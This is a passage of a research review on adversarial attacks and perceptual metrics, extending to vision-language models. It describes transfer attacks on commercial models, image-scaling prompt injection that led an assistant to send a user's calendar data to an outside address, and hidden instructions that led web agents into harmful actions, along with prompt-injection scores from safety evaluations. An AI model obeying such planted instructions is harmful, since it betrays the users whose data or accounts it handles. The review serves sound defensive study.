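| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

The best model resisted all five attacks on 32.5% of pictures, although it had trained on none of them. Nearly all of its advantage over the L2-trained model came from warping and recoloring, the two changes that pixel norms describe worst, and it was slightly weaker than that model against the other three attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 72.6%, compared with 75.3% for the L2-trained model and 89.1% for the ordinary network.

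This is good evidence that an LPIPS limit covers a wider range of changes than a norm does. It's weaker evidence that the match with human vision is the reason, because the strength of the training attacks also matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, self-bounded training at a nominal limit of 0.5 gave 21.9% accuracy against four attacks together, but much of the benefit came from training attacks that exceeded the limit. When Laidlaw and colleagues made the training attacks obey it, accuracy fell to 5.8%.

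The best CIFAR-10 result, 27.8%, came from a model trained at an AlexNet limit of 1, twice the limit used in testing, but that model classified only 71.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. Training directly on all four attacks reached 21.4%, with 84.0% accuracy on unaltered pictures, about level with the self-bounded model's 21.9% and 82.4%. However, training on all four took four times as long and required knowing the attacks in advance. Azizmalayeri and Rohban's L2 penalty later did better against unseen attacks.

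LPA reduced the best ImageNet model to 2.4% accuracy, but the result depends heavily on which network measures the distance. LPA left the classifier's accuracy at 39.6% or higher when the classifier's own features set the limit, and at 4.2% or lower when AlexNet's features did. The two limits should have been roughly equal, because AlexNet's distances are about twice as large and Laidlaw and colleagues had halved the limit for attacks that used the classifier's own features. The classifier had learned to resist changes that are small by its own features, but that robustness mostly failed to carry over to another version of the same metric.

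### Attacks on the metric itself

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so small changes to a picture can distort the metric's output too. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily this happens. They used triplets of a reference picture and two distorted copies, and kept the 12,227 for which every rater had chosen the same copy as closer to the reference. They altered that copy until the metric ranked it as farther from the reference than the other.

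To make the search possible, they gave each triplet a loss. If s₁ is the distance from the reference to the closer copy and s₂ the distance to the other, the attack raises

$$\left(\frac{s_2}{s_1+s_2}-1\right)^2$$

The ranking flips once the fraction drops below one half.

Every metric in the table is vulnerable to such attacks. The first column shows how often each metric agreed with people before the attack, and the other columns show the share of those correct rankings that each attack overturned. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the fast gradient sign method could change each value by up to about 6/255, and projected gradient descent by up to about 4/255.

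| Metric | Agreed with people | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS | 91% | 27% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 64% | 78% | 82% |

LPIPS matched human judgments most often, but two of the three attacks overturned its judgments more easily than those of any other metric. DISTS, another learned metric, was nearly as accurate and much more robust to the gradient attacks, so a metric can be accurate without being as fragile as LPIPS.

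An attacker doesn't need access to a perceptual metric to fool it. Ghildyal and Liu designed image changes to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, combining slight warping with noise, and then tested them on other metrics. The strongest version overturned 43% of the correct rankings by LPIPS with a different network, 33% of those by DISTS and 12% of those by L2.

These tests assume that people's choices stay the same after the attack. Ghildyal and Liu checked this by eye and by measuring the average pixel error, which was about 1.3/255 for the projected gradient attack on LPIPS. That is probably too small to change people's choices. The assumption is less certain for the one-pixel attack, since the pictures were only 64 pixels wide and a single bright dot can stand out.

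The effect of such an attack on a defense depends on whether it raises or lowers the LPIPS distance. Ghildyal and Liu made LPIPS too large for changes that people would hardly notice. An LPIPS limit then excludes some invisible changes, so training a defense under that limit does not cover them. The opposite error, a small LPIPS distance for a conspicuous change, lets an attacker pass that change off as imperceptible. The gap between PPGD and LPA in the viewing study suggests this second error, which can occur without any attack. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 study of detectors for generated images, notes that JPEG compression gets low LPIPS scores even when it leaves significant artifacts.

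### Metrics trained to resist attack

The obvious defense is to train the metric adversarially. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) did this in *R-LPIPS* by retraining the weights that LPIPS puts on AlexNet's activations, using attacked versions of the distorted pictures, and leaving AlexNet unchanged. The gain in robustness was modest. On pictures distorted by neural networks, an L∞ attack of 8/255 lowered the agreement score of ordinary LPIPS from 83.5 to 70.0, and that of R-LPIPS from 83.0 to 75.2.

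Ghazanfari and colleagues also searched for L∞ changes of up to 0.05 that push LPIPS as high as possible. Nearly every picture in their ImageNet test scored above 0.5, which they treat as the point where people can see a difference. Because they consider a change of 0.05 nearly imperceptible, they conclude that LPIPS failed. But 0.05 is almost 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and Laidlaw and colleagues' participants noticed 39% of changes at 8/255, so some of those high scores may have been correct. Laidlaw and colleagues' study doesn't support 0.5 as a visibility threshold either. Participants noticed between 9% and 27% of changes made under that limit, and the study used a version of LPIPS with a different scale.

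The same caution applies to their attack on perceptual adversarial training. When they replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the Lagrangian attack and kept the limit at 0.5, accuracy fell from 2.1% to 0.0% for one CIFAR-10 model and from 9.8% to 0.2% for the other. R-LPIPS gives smaller distances than LPIPS to the same adversarial noise, so a limit of 0.5 may simply allow larger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues say the changes are invisible, but they provide only example pictures and report no viewing test.

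*LipSim* (2023) introduces a perceptual metric that uses a 1-Lipschitz network, so changing a picture can't move its features farther than the picture itself moves in L2 distance. This guarantees that if one picture is closer to the reference than another by a wide enough margin, no sufficiently small L2 change can reverse the order.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, object that R-LPIPS and LipSim lose too much accuracy on unattacked pictures. They adversarially trained two large image networks, CLIP and DINO, at an L∞ limit of 4/255, and used the distance between a network's final outputs for two pictures as the metric. They tested it on two datasets of human judgments. For NIGHTS, people chose which of two generated pictures was more like a third in features such as pose, color and layout. For BAPPS,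 the dataset used to fit LPIPS, they compared distorted patches of photographs.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO, robust | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, robust | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 20.3% |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, but here it made both metrics agree more with human choices even on images that weren't attacked. Under attack, the trained metrics were robust on NIGHTS but did poorly on BAPPS, where they scored 20 to 24%, compared with 50% for random guessing. BAPPS is more relevant to a distance limit, because its distorted patches resemble altered pixels more than the pose changes in NIGHTS do.

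A robust metric has other uses. Croce and colleagues tried theirs in a filter that detects unsafe images by comparing them with known examples. Under L∞ attacks of 8/255 designed to get unsafe images past the filter, it was 75% accurate, while its competitors fell below 40%.

R-LPIPS, LipSim and the metrics of Croce and colleagues all use an Lp limit to define the changes a metric should ignore, so their training still depends on the norm. In the viewing study, people called 11% of pairs different at 4/255, compared with 4% of identical pairs. A small norm ball is therefore a fair first approximation of the changes a metric should treat as minor, though it omits the slight rotations and shifts that people also overlook.

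### Low scores as evidence of stealth

Many attack papers now use perceptual metrics in place of viewers. *DASH* is a clear example. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combine ten existing attacks, most of them norm-bounded. At each stage, every attack produces an altered picture, and DASH blends them into a weighted average, which becomes the input to the next stage. It learns the weights by minimizing

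$$1.3\, f_y(\tilde x) + \big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\tilde x)\big)$$

where f_y is the model's confidence in the correct class. A low value means that the model has lost confidence in the right answer while the picture still scores as similar to the original.

DASH succeeded 97.6% of the time against Bartoldson and colleagues' record-holding CIFAR-10 network. The network's RobustBench score remains valid because DASH has no overall norm limit. AutoAttack succeeded 73.2% of the time in the same comparison, but the network gets only about 26% of pictures wrong at RobustBench's limit, so the attacks in this comparison seem to have been allowed to change the pictures more than the benchmark permits.

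Chaining stages also changes the image more. On a CIFAR-100 model, going from one stage to two raised the success rate from 72.9% to 100%, but LPIPS rose from 0.0027 to 0.0115 and SSIM fell from 98.5 to 94.6 out of 100. So DASH's advantage comes partly from larger changes to the image and only partly from a better blend.

Nafi and colleagues judge stealth by SSIM, LPIPS and FID, which compares the statistics of two whole sets of pictures. These scores don't always agree on which attack is stealthier. An L2 attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 succeeded 97.3% of the time against the Bartoldson network, nearly as often as DASH. Its pictures are closer to the originals by SSIM (95.3 against 93.9), but DASH's are closer by LPIPS (0.013 against 0.021). Nobody asked viewers to compare the pictures, which could settle the question. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp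 Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) nevertheless cite DASH as a demonstration of "superior perceptual quality".

Under an L1 limit, an attacker can concentrate the change in a few values or spread it over many. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran three L1 attacks on an ImageNet classifier under the same limit of 20, then repeated them with a cap on the change to any single value.

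| Attack | Cap per value | Success rate | Median LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | None | 89.4% | 0.0155 |
| APGD | 4/255 | 85.5% | 0.0049 |
| SLIDE | None | 86.6% | 0.0098 |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 83.7% | 0.0073 |
| FMN | None | 90.1% | 0.0041 |
| FMN | 8/255 | 88.6% | 0.0025 |

Without a cap, the three attacks had similar success rates, but their median LPIPS differed almost fourfold. One likely reason is that FMN searches for the smallest change that works and may leave part of the limit unused. With a cap, APGD's median LPIPS fell by about two thirds, and it kept most of its success rate. An L1 limit is therefore a poor predictor of how far a successful attack will be from the original under LPIPS. Shirian and colleagues say their results support lower measured distortion, "not human imperceptibility".

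*RAID* makes the same distinction for its attacked pictures. Their average LPIPS was 0.09 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. The standard deviation at 8/255 was 0.07, nearly as large as the average, so pictures attacked under the same norm limit can have very different LPIPS scores.

Attacks with the same LPIPS score can also have very different scores on other metrics. At 16/255, RAID's average LPIPS was 0.24 and its SSIM was 0.63. One attack in the study of generated-image detectors also had an LPIPS of about 0.24, but its SSIM was about 0.96. The pictures and perhaps the LPIPS versions differ, but a reader could conclude from the LPIPS score alone that the second attack is easy to see, and from the SSIM score alone that it is hard to see.

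Some researchers respond by reporting more metrics. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses nine, on the grounds that any single metric can be attacked and that the metrics disagree on adversarial images. This makes it harder to choose a flattering score, but it doesn't replace testing with viewers. Viewers ranked Fazlija and colleagues' attacks in nearly the reverse of the order given by eight combined metrics.

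Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a cheap check before a viewing study. It consistently flagged the altered pictures from four of the six attacks, while people spotted those from all six. Such a check can expose some false claims of imperceptibility, but passing it is only weak evidence that people won't notice the changes.

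## Tests on commercial models that take images and sound

People now show pictures mostly to vision-language models, which take an image together with text and answer in sentences. Some also take sound. Researchers often test these models under the same limits they used on classifiers, an L∞ change of at most 8/255 or 16/255.

### Why the old limits carried over

A vision-language model usually contains a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of features for the language model to process. The encoder works much like an image classifier without its last layer, so attackers could reuse their methods for attacking classifiers. According to *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026), early work used the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, and found that vision-language models inherited the weaknesses of their encoders. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language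 models* (2026) still uses a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method, applied only through the encoder, against four open models.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, which introduces an attack called M-Attack-V2, also takes its test pictures from a 2017 competition on attacking image classifiers. That competition set L∞ limits from 4/255 to 16/255, and M-Attack-V2 uses 16/255 by default. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* lists 8/255 simply as the "standard" limit. In both studies, the researchers chose the limit before checking whether the changes were visible.

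### What an attacker gains

An attack on a vision-language model can change a whole answer, not just a single label as with a classifier, and this can affect what a person or program does next. Making an answer wrong is much easier than choosing what it says, so *VisInject* (2026) scores the two separately. It measures how far the answer departs from the one for the clean picture, and whether it contains the attacker's chosen content.

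An attacker can also do damage without changing the answer, and this damage would not show up in robust accuracy. Some systems accept a model's answer only if the model seems confident, and otherwise pass the question to a person. The study of model confidence attacked four open models with white-box access and a limit of 8/255, and required every answer to stay the same, character for character. The attack lowered confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones. One confidence check, set to let through 10% of wrong answers on clean pictures, accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. Even without knowing which answers were correct, an attacker could push both confidence measures tested in this setting below chance.

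### Attacks on models nobody outside can inspect

Outsiders have only black-box access to commercial models, so M-Attack-V2 builds the altered picture on public encoders and relies on the effect carrying over. It starts with a source picture x and a target picture x_t, and looks for a small change that makes the encoders treat the first like the second:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(f_j(x+\delta),\, f_j(x_t)\big)$$

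Here f_j gives the features from the j-th of m encoders, and the cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. An earlier version compared random crops of the two pictures, one pair at a time. The gradients from successive crops were almost unrelated, even when the crops overlapped heavily. These encoders cut a picture into a fixed grid of squares, so a shift of a few pixels changes what falls into every square. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over several crops, which cancels part of this variation, and also aims at a few pictures similar to the target.

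To score the attack, the researchers asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture. A judge model then rated how well the description matched the target, and a score of at least 0.3 out of 1 counted as a success.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% | 61% |
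| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The first three columns come from 100 pairs of pictures and the last from 1,000. Results from the smaller test are noisy. In another run at 16/255, the attack succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 76% against GPT-6 Luna. That run also included Claude Sonnet 5.5, against which the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

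A successful attack often produces only a partial match to the target. The researchers also checked descriptions against human-written keywords for each target. All the keywords appeared in 48% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's descriptions, 20% of GPT-6 Astra's and 16% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. So an attacker is much more likely to get a model to describe the false scene roughly than precisely.

Testing new models only with older attacks can make them look safer than they are. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a 2023 study whose altered images misled Google's Bard 22% of the time, Bing Chat 26%, GPT-4V 45% and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot 86%. In the M-Attack-V2 tests, that study's method at 16/255 succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 11% of the time, compared with 60% for M-Attack-V2.

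Reasoning about the image didn't do much to prevent attacks either. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time against o3, an OpenAI model that reasons about images before it answers. In some cases o3's output mentioned suspicious marks in the image but still described the attacker's target.

### What the viewers' answers imply

The M-Attack-V2 paper reports two viewing tests. In one, people saw 50 pictures in random order, half of them altered, and labeled each "perturbed" or "clean". They identified 42% of the altered pictures at a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The paper stresses that 58% of the altered pictures went unnoticed at the higher limit, even though the viewers were looking for changes.

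False alarms, clean pictures that viewers labeled "perturbed", were rare: 2% in the 16/255 test and 6.9% in the 8/255 test.

Vision scientists combine the two rates into a sensitivity index, d′, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{altered pictures flagged}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{clean pictures flagged})$$

An index of 0 means that people can't tell altered pictures from clean ones. Under the same theory, people who had to choose between one altered and one clean picture would pick the altered one with probability Φ(d′/√2).

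| | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures flagged | 27.4% | 42% |
| Clean pictures flagged | 6.9% | 2% |
| Sensitivity index d′ | 0.88 | 1.85 |
| Predicted correct in a forced choice | 73% | 90% |

By the common standard of 75% correct, the changes at 8/255 are just below the just noticeable difference and those at 16/255 are well above it. The viewers at 16/255 seem to have said "perturbed" only when they were fairly sure, so the 42% understates how much they could see. The conversion to d′ assumes that people's impressions of clean and altered pictures vary equally, and it is very sensitive to the low false-alarm rate. If viewers had flagged 4% of clean pictures instead of 2%, d′ would be about 1.55, and the changes would still be far from invisible.

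False alarms matter even more when screening real uploads, where altered pictures are presumably rare. They can make even a moderator who is quite sensitive to the noise of little use as a filter. If one upload in 1,000 were altered at 16/255 and a moderator performed exactly like these viewers, only about 2% of the pictures the moderator flagged would be altered.

The second test compared four attacks, all at 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack. They were told that exactly half were perturbed, though all 40 were, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack pictures, 54% of those from the 2023 method, and about 30% of those from each version of M-Attack.

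Viewers had to pick 20 of the 40 pictures, which fixed the average at 50%, so the test ranks the attacks but can't show whether any of them goes unnoticed. The 30% therefore doesn't mean that viewers missed the other 70%. All four attacks stayed within the same L∞ limit, yet some were far more conspicuous than others. The L1 and L2 norms wouldn't have predicted the order either, because the 2023 method made slightly larger changes than AnyAttack under both norms and viewers picked it much less often.

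### A crop as a yardstick

The study of model confidence compared the attacked pictures with two harmless edits, using LPIPS (lower means more similar) and SSIM (higher means more similar). It did not test the pictures on human viewers.

| Change to the picture | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Crop by two pixels and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Near-lossless JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |

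The researchers conclude that the attack is about as large as a minor everyday edit, but comparing it with the crop favors that conclusion. Trimming two pixels and stretching the picture back shifts edges throughout by a pixel or so. People hardly ever notice this, but it worsens both the SSIM and LPIPS scores. The crop's SSIM of 0.696 therefore reflects the metric's sensitivity to small shifts more than any visible change. JPEG compression is the fairer comparison because, like the attack, it leaves everything in place, and the attack's LPIPS is about 11 times higher than JPEG's.

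The averages also hide a good deal of variation, since the worst attacked picture had an LPIPS of 0.385, nearly six times the mean.

Other recent papers treat such scores as evidence of stealth. *Seeing No Evil* (2026), which attacks a model's attention to its safety instructions, calls its pictures at 16/255 "visually indistinguishable" from the originals and cites an SSIM of 0.990. The confidence study reported an SSIM of only 0.892 at half that limit. The two papers used different pictures and perhaps different settings, which is a good reason not to judge visibility by an SSIM score. *VisInject* uses the L∞ limit and PSNR as its measures of stealth. PSNR ranks pictures the same way L2 does, so both measures are norms in practice.

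Whether patches are less noticeable than noise over a whole picture is also disputed. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) argues that visibility depends on both the strength of a change and the area it covers, so noise over a whole picture is more noticeable than a few patches. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Sen and colleagues' viewers noticed a change confined to a box on the panda at a lower strength than a change to the entire picture.

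### Attacks with no distance to measure

The simplest way to put an instruction into a picture is to write it as visible text. Black letters on a white background change pixels by the full range of their values, which exceeds the usual L∞ limits, but a person may take the text for a caption or a shop sign.

Other instructions appear only after software resizes the picture. Many services shrink large images before a model reads them, and fine detail that means nothing at full size can merge into legible text. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated this on Google's Gemini web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products. On Gemini's command-line tool, an ordinary-looking picture led the assistant to send a user's calendar data to an outside address. The tool had been configured to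 approve such actions without asking. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so its work shows that the attack is possible on real products but not how reliable it is.

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan, 2025) reports that resizing attacks succeeded 84.5% of the time when software repeatedly adjusted the picture based on the model's answers, compared with 32.1% for fixed pictures.

In a later study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about what such numbers mean. They generated 300 pictures with hidden instructions and finalized them before querying any commercial model. They counted an attack only if the model failed to report the instruction at 512×512 pixels but reported it after the picture was shrunk. The table gives the average over four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

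| Size after shrinking | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| 64×64 | 58.75% |
| 128×128 | 17.68% |
| 224×224 | 6.85% |
| 336×336 | 5.60% |

The attack is strong only when the picture is shrunk to the size of a large icon. Zhao and colleagues describe this shrinking as a stress test, not as something commercial systems normally do.

Models can also read a hidden instruction without following it. In a test with web agents, which are models that operate a browser, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction 67.67% of the time but took a relevant harmful action only 4.00% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. With comparison images, Gemini took such actions 2.33% of the time and GPT-4o 1.67%. If each agent saw all 300 pictures, Gemini took 12 harmful actions with the hidden instruction and 7 with the comparison images, while GPT-4o took 11 and 5. Differences this small could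 be due to chance.

A generator made these pictures from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with, and no distance limit, however generous, could cover them. "Hidden" here means only that a model didn't report the text at full size. Zhao and colleagues make no claim about what people would see.

Their defense reads the picture at several sizes and rejects it if text keeps turning up in the small versions but not in the large one. On 70 attacked pictures, this cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and it rejected none of the 70 matched clean ones. JPEG compression, blurring and similar filters barely changed the success rate. The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge, however. Under a stricter judge that required an exact match, the same attack succeeded 15.7% of the time without the defense and 5.7% with it.

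As a simpler remedy, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If a service must shrink them, Trail of Bits recommends showing users the version the model receives. It also recommends that text in a picture never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent. This rule would also stop instructions written in plain sight.

Sound raises the same problem. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, names audio conversion as another step where planted instructions could emerge. Attackers can also use sounds that everyone hears. A car horn added to a recording is a very large change, whether measured by peak loudness or by energy, and it exceeds any masking threshold, yet few listeners would find it odd. In Roh and colleagues' codec attack on banking requests,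 the added sound is probably audible, but listeners might take it for a bad connection.

### What safety evaluations measure

Developers publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several kinds of test that bear on images and agents:

| Test | What the attacker does | What OpenAI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Image input | Sends a forbidden request that combines text and a picture | Whether the response is safe |
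| Fixed jailbreaks | Uses a set of prompts that attacker models wrote in advance | Share of prompts refused |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Adapts to the model's replies over a conversation | Whether the model withstands every one of n attempts |
| Prompt injection | Plants instructions in content that an agent reads | Share of attacks resisted |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse. OpenAI does not describe any of these tests in terms of a distance limit. It uses the word "budget" to mean the number of attempts an attacker gets, not the size of a change.

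Anthropic likewise organizes its agent tests by attacker and by setting. It uses outside red teams (people hired to attack the model), adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, and it tests coding, computer use and browsing separately. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more than anything else in its agent tests. Academic testers also combine methods. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) uses fixed sets of harmful requests and established jailbreaks.

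In reported tests, the newest models resist nearly all attacks. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections by OpenAI's automated attacker, up from 96.23% for the previous model. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In an outside test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

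These are large improvements, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be about 19%. Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks are probably much easier to hijack than others. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. OpenAI's multi-turn test and Gray Swan's 15-attempt test account for retries by counting a single success as a failure of the defense.

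OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and the 99.79% comes from evaluations against that attacker. As with adversarial training under one norm, the score may not carry over to other attacks. To address this, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts in its jailbreak tests from an attacker it had kept out of training. Gray Swan's outside test serves a similar purpose for prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed when attacks came directly through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

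GPT-6 Astra has both kinds of score, so it is the clearest example of what each one misses. It resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in OpenAI's test but misdescribed 53% of pictures in the larger M-Attack-V2 test. These results don't conflict, because the tests measure different failures. To resist an injection, a model must recognize an instruction that the user didn't give and decline to follow it. An M-Attack-V2 picture makes the model misidentify the scene without giving it any instruction, so training it to distrust outside commands probably does little to help. OpenAI's image input test wouldn't detect the problem either, because it scores whether the model answers forbidden requests safely, and a harmless description of the wrong scene would count as safe.

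Conversely, a norm-based score would detect the misdescribed pictures but miss the written sign, the shrunken instruction and the car horn. It would also miss an attacker who gets the model to comply over ten messages.

A norm-bounded attack is also easy to rerun on next year's model, though the 2023 method shows that an old attack may reveal little. Adaptive attackers, by contrast, keep improving, which makes their results more realistic but harder to compare from year to year. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tries to keep the comparison fair by giving two generations of models the same prompts. For the second generation alone, it collected 34,848 human ratings of 2,904 responses, 12 per response.

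## What real attackers do and whether they need to go unnoticed

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to organize their work around attackers, similar to how OpenAI and Anthropic much later organized their safety tests. They looked at more than fifty papers on defenses. In nearly all of them, the attacker received a random input and could make only a small change to it, as measured by an Lp norm. They then searched for a real attacker who works under those rules.

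### From an invisible change to any input at all

Their range of attackers depends on what the input must still do and on whether the attacker can choose where to start.

| What the attacker's input must do | Starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Look identical to the original | Given | None found |
| Keep the original's content | Given | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Look like a genuine input | Attacker's choice | Passing a face-recognition camera and guards in disguise |
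| Deliver a payload | Attacker's choice | Spam, malware |
| Nothing in particular | Attacker's choice | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The attacker's starting point matters because the size of a change can only be measured against an original, and a spammer who composes a picture from scratch has no original.

In the boxing example, a pirate wants to show the match to people who haven't paid, and a platform's software compares each stream with the copyrighted one. The pirate has to start from that particular video, and viewers must be able to follow the fight. But the viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of someone's television screen, and pirates use such tricks. These changes are far larger than any of the usual Lp limits allow.

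The most common example in the defense papers was a stop sign, altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. A subtle pattern takes expertise to compute, has to keep working as the light and viewing angle change, and may not work on the model in the car. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and is more reliable. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers need a safeguard against missing signs anyway.

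Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which an attacker's input had to be indistinguishable from the original. They accept that a subtle attack can be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer, but an attacker who can't find an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from another input. The tampered ballot printer that Kamal and colleagues studied comes closer to such a case, but its marks only have to look normal to voters who have no clean copy.

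### Why small changes might matter anyway

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, still defends the study of small changes as basic research. On this view, the norm ball is a test of generalization and is justified even without a real attacker. The original hope was that a solution to this easy problem would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the best defenses train directly on the metric used to test them and don't seem to generalize.

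Carlini and colleagues defend norm-based tests as a minimum requirement for security, but a model that passes them may be no harder to attack. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST defense, which had withstood attacks within its L∞ limit, by altering only the background around each digit. The digits stayed easy to read, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the model, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model.

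A norm-bounded defense also has a price, because it makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare this price with the benefit. A slightly more general version of their calculation goes as follows. Suppose that a fraction p of inputs are attacks within the limit, that an undefended model gets all of these wrong, and that a mistake on an attack costs k times as much as any other mistake. If A and A_r are the accuracies of the undefended and defended models on ordinary inputs, and R is the defended model's accuracy under attack, the two models do equally well when

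$$(1-p)(A - A_r) = k\,p\,R$$

The left side is what the defense loses on ordinary inputs, and the right side is what it saves on attacks. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse scores 93.6% on ordinary pictures and 73.1% under attack, while the best undefended models score 99.5% on ordinary pictures. If all mistakes cost the same, MeanSparse is the better choice only when more than about 7.5% of inputs are attacks. If a mistake on an attack costs 100 times as much, 0.08% is enough. (This leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can cost 100 to 1,000 times more for a robust model.)

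So the security case for these defenses depends heavily on how often anyone attacks this way.

### What phishers change

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for such attacks, first in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

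Apruzzese and colleagues then turned to a security company whose detector uses image classifiers to recognize phishing pages, fake websites that imitate a well-known brand to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages connected with the 40 most imitated sites, and these went to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples.

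The phishers used simple tricks. On 25 pages they changed the style of the company's name, on 23 they blurred the logo, and on 20 they cropped the logo or other parts of the page. They left the company's name out of 16 pages and the logo out of 13. Some pages had misspellings such as "Passwrd", which keep software from finding the login form. Nothing about the pages suggested that anyone had computed a gradient, and phishers have used tricks like these against text-reading software for decades.

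People look at these pages, so phishers do care about appearances. But victims compare the page with their memory of the real one, and they may not notice a missing logo. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed real evasive pages to 126 people. Some pages fooled most of them, and others were easy to recognize as phishing. A phisher needs the page to fool its victim, and the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of whether it will.

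Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a contest in which contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. They could change the pages' code as much as they liked, but the pages had to look the same. Four teams beat every detector on every page. The winners, a team of two, used the fewest queries (320) but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. One person working alone had finished by day 12 with 608 queries. The number of queries, like a norm, is easy to compute but can be a poor measure of the effort behind an attack.

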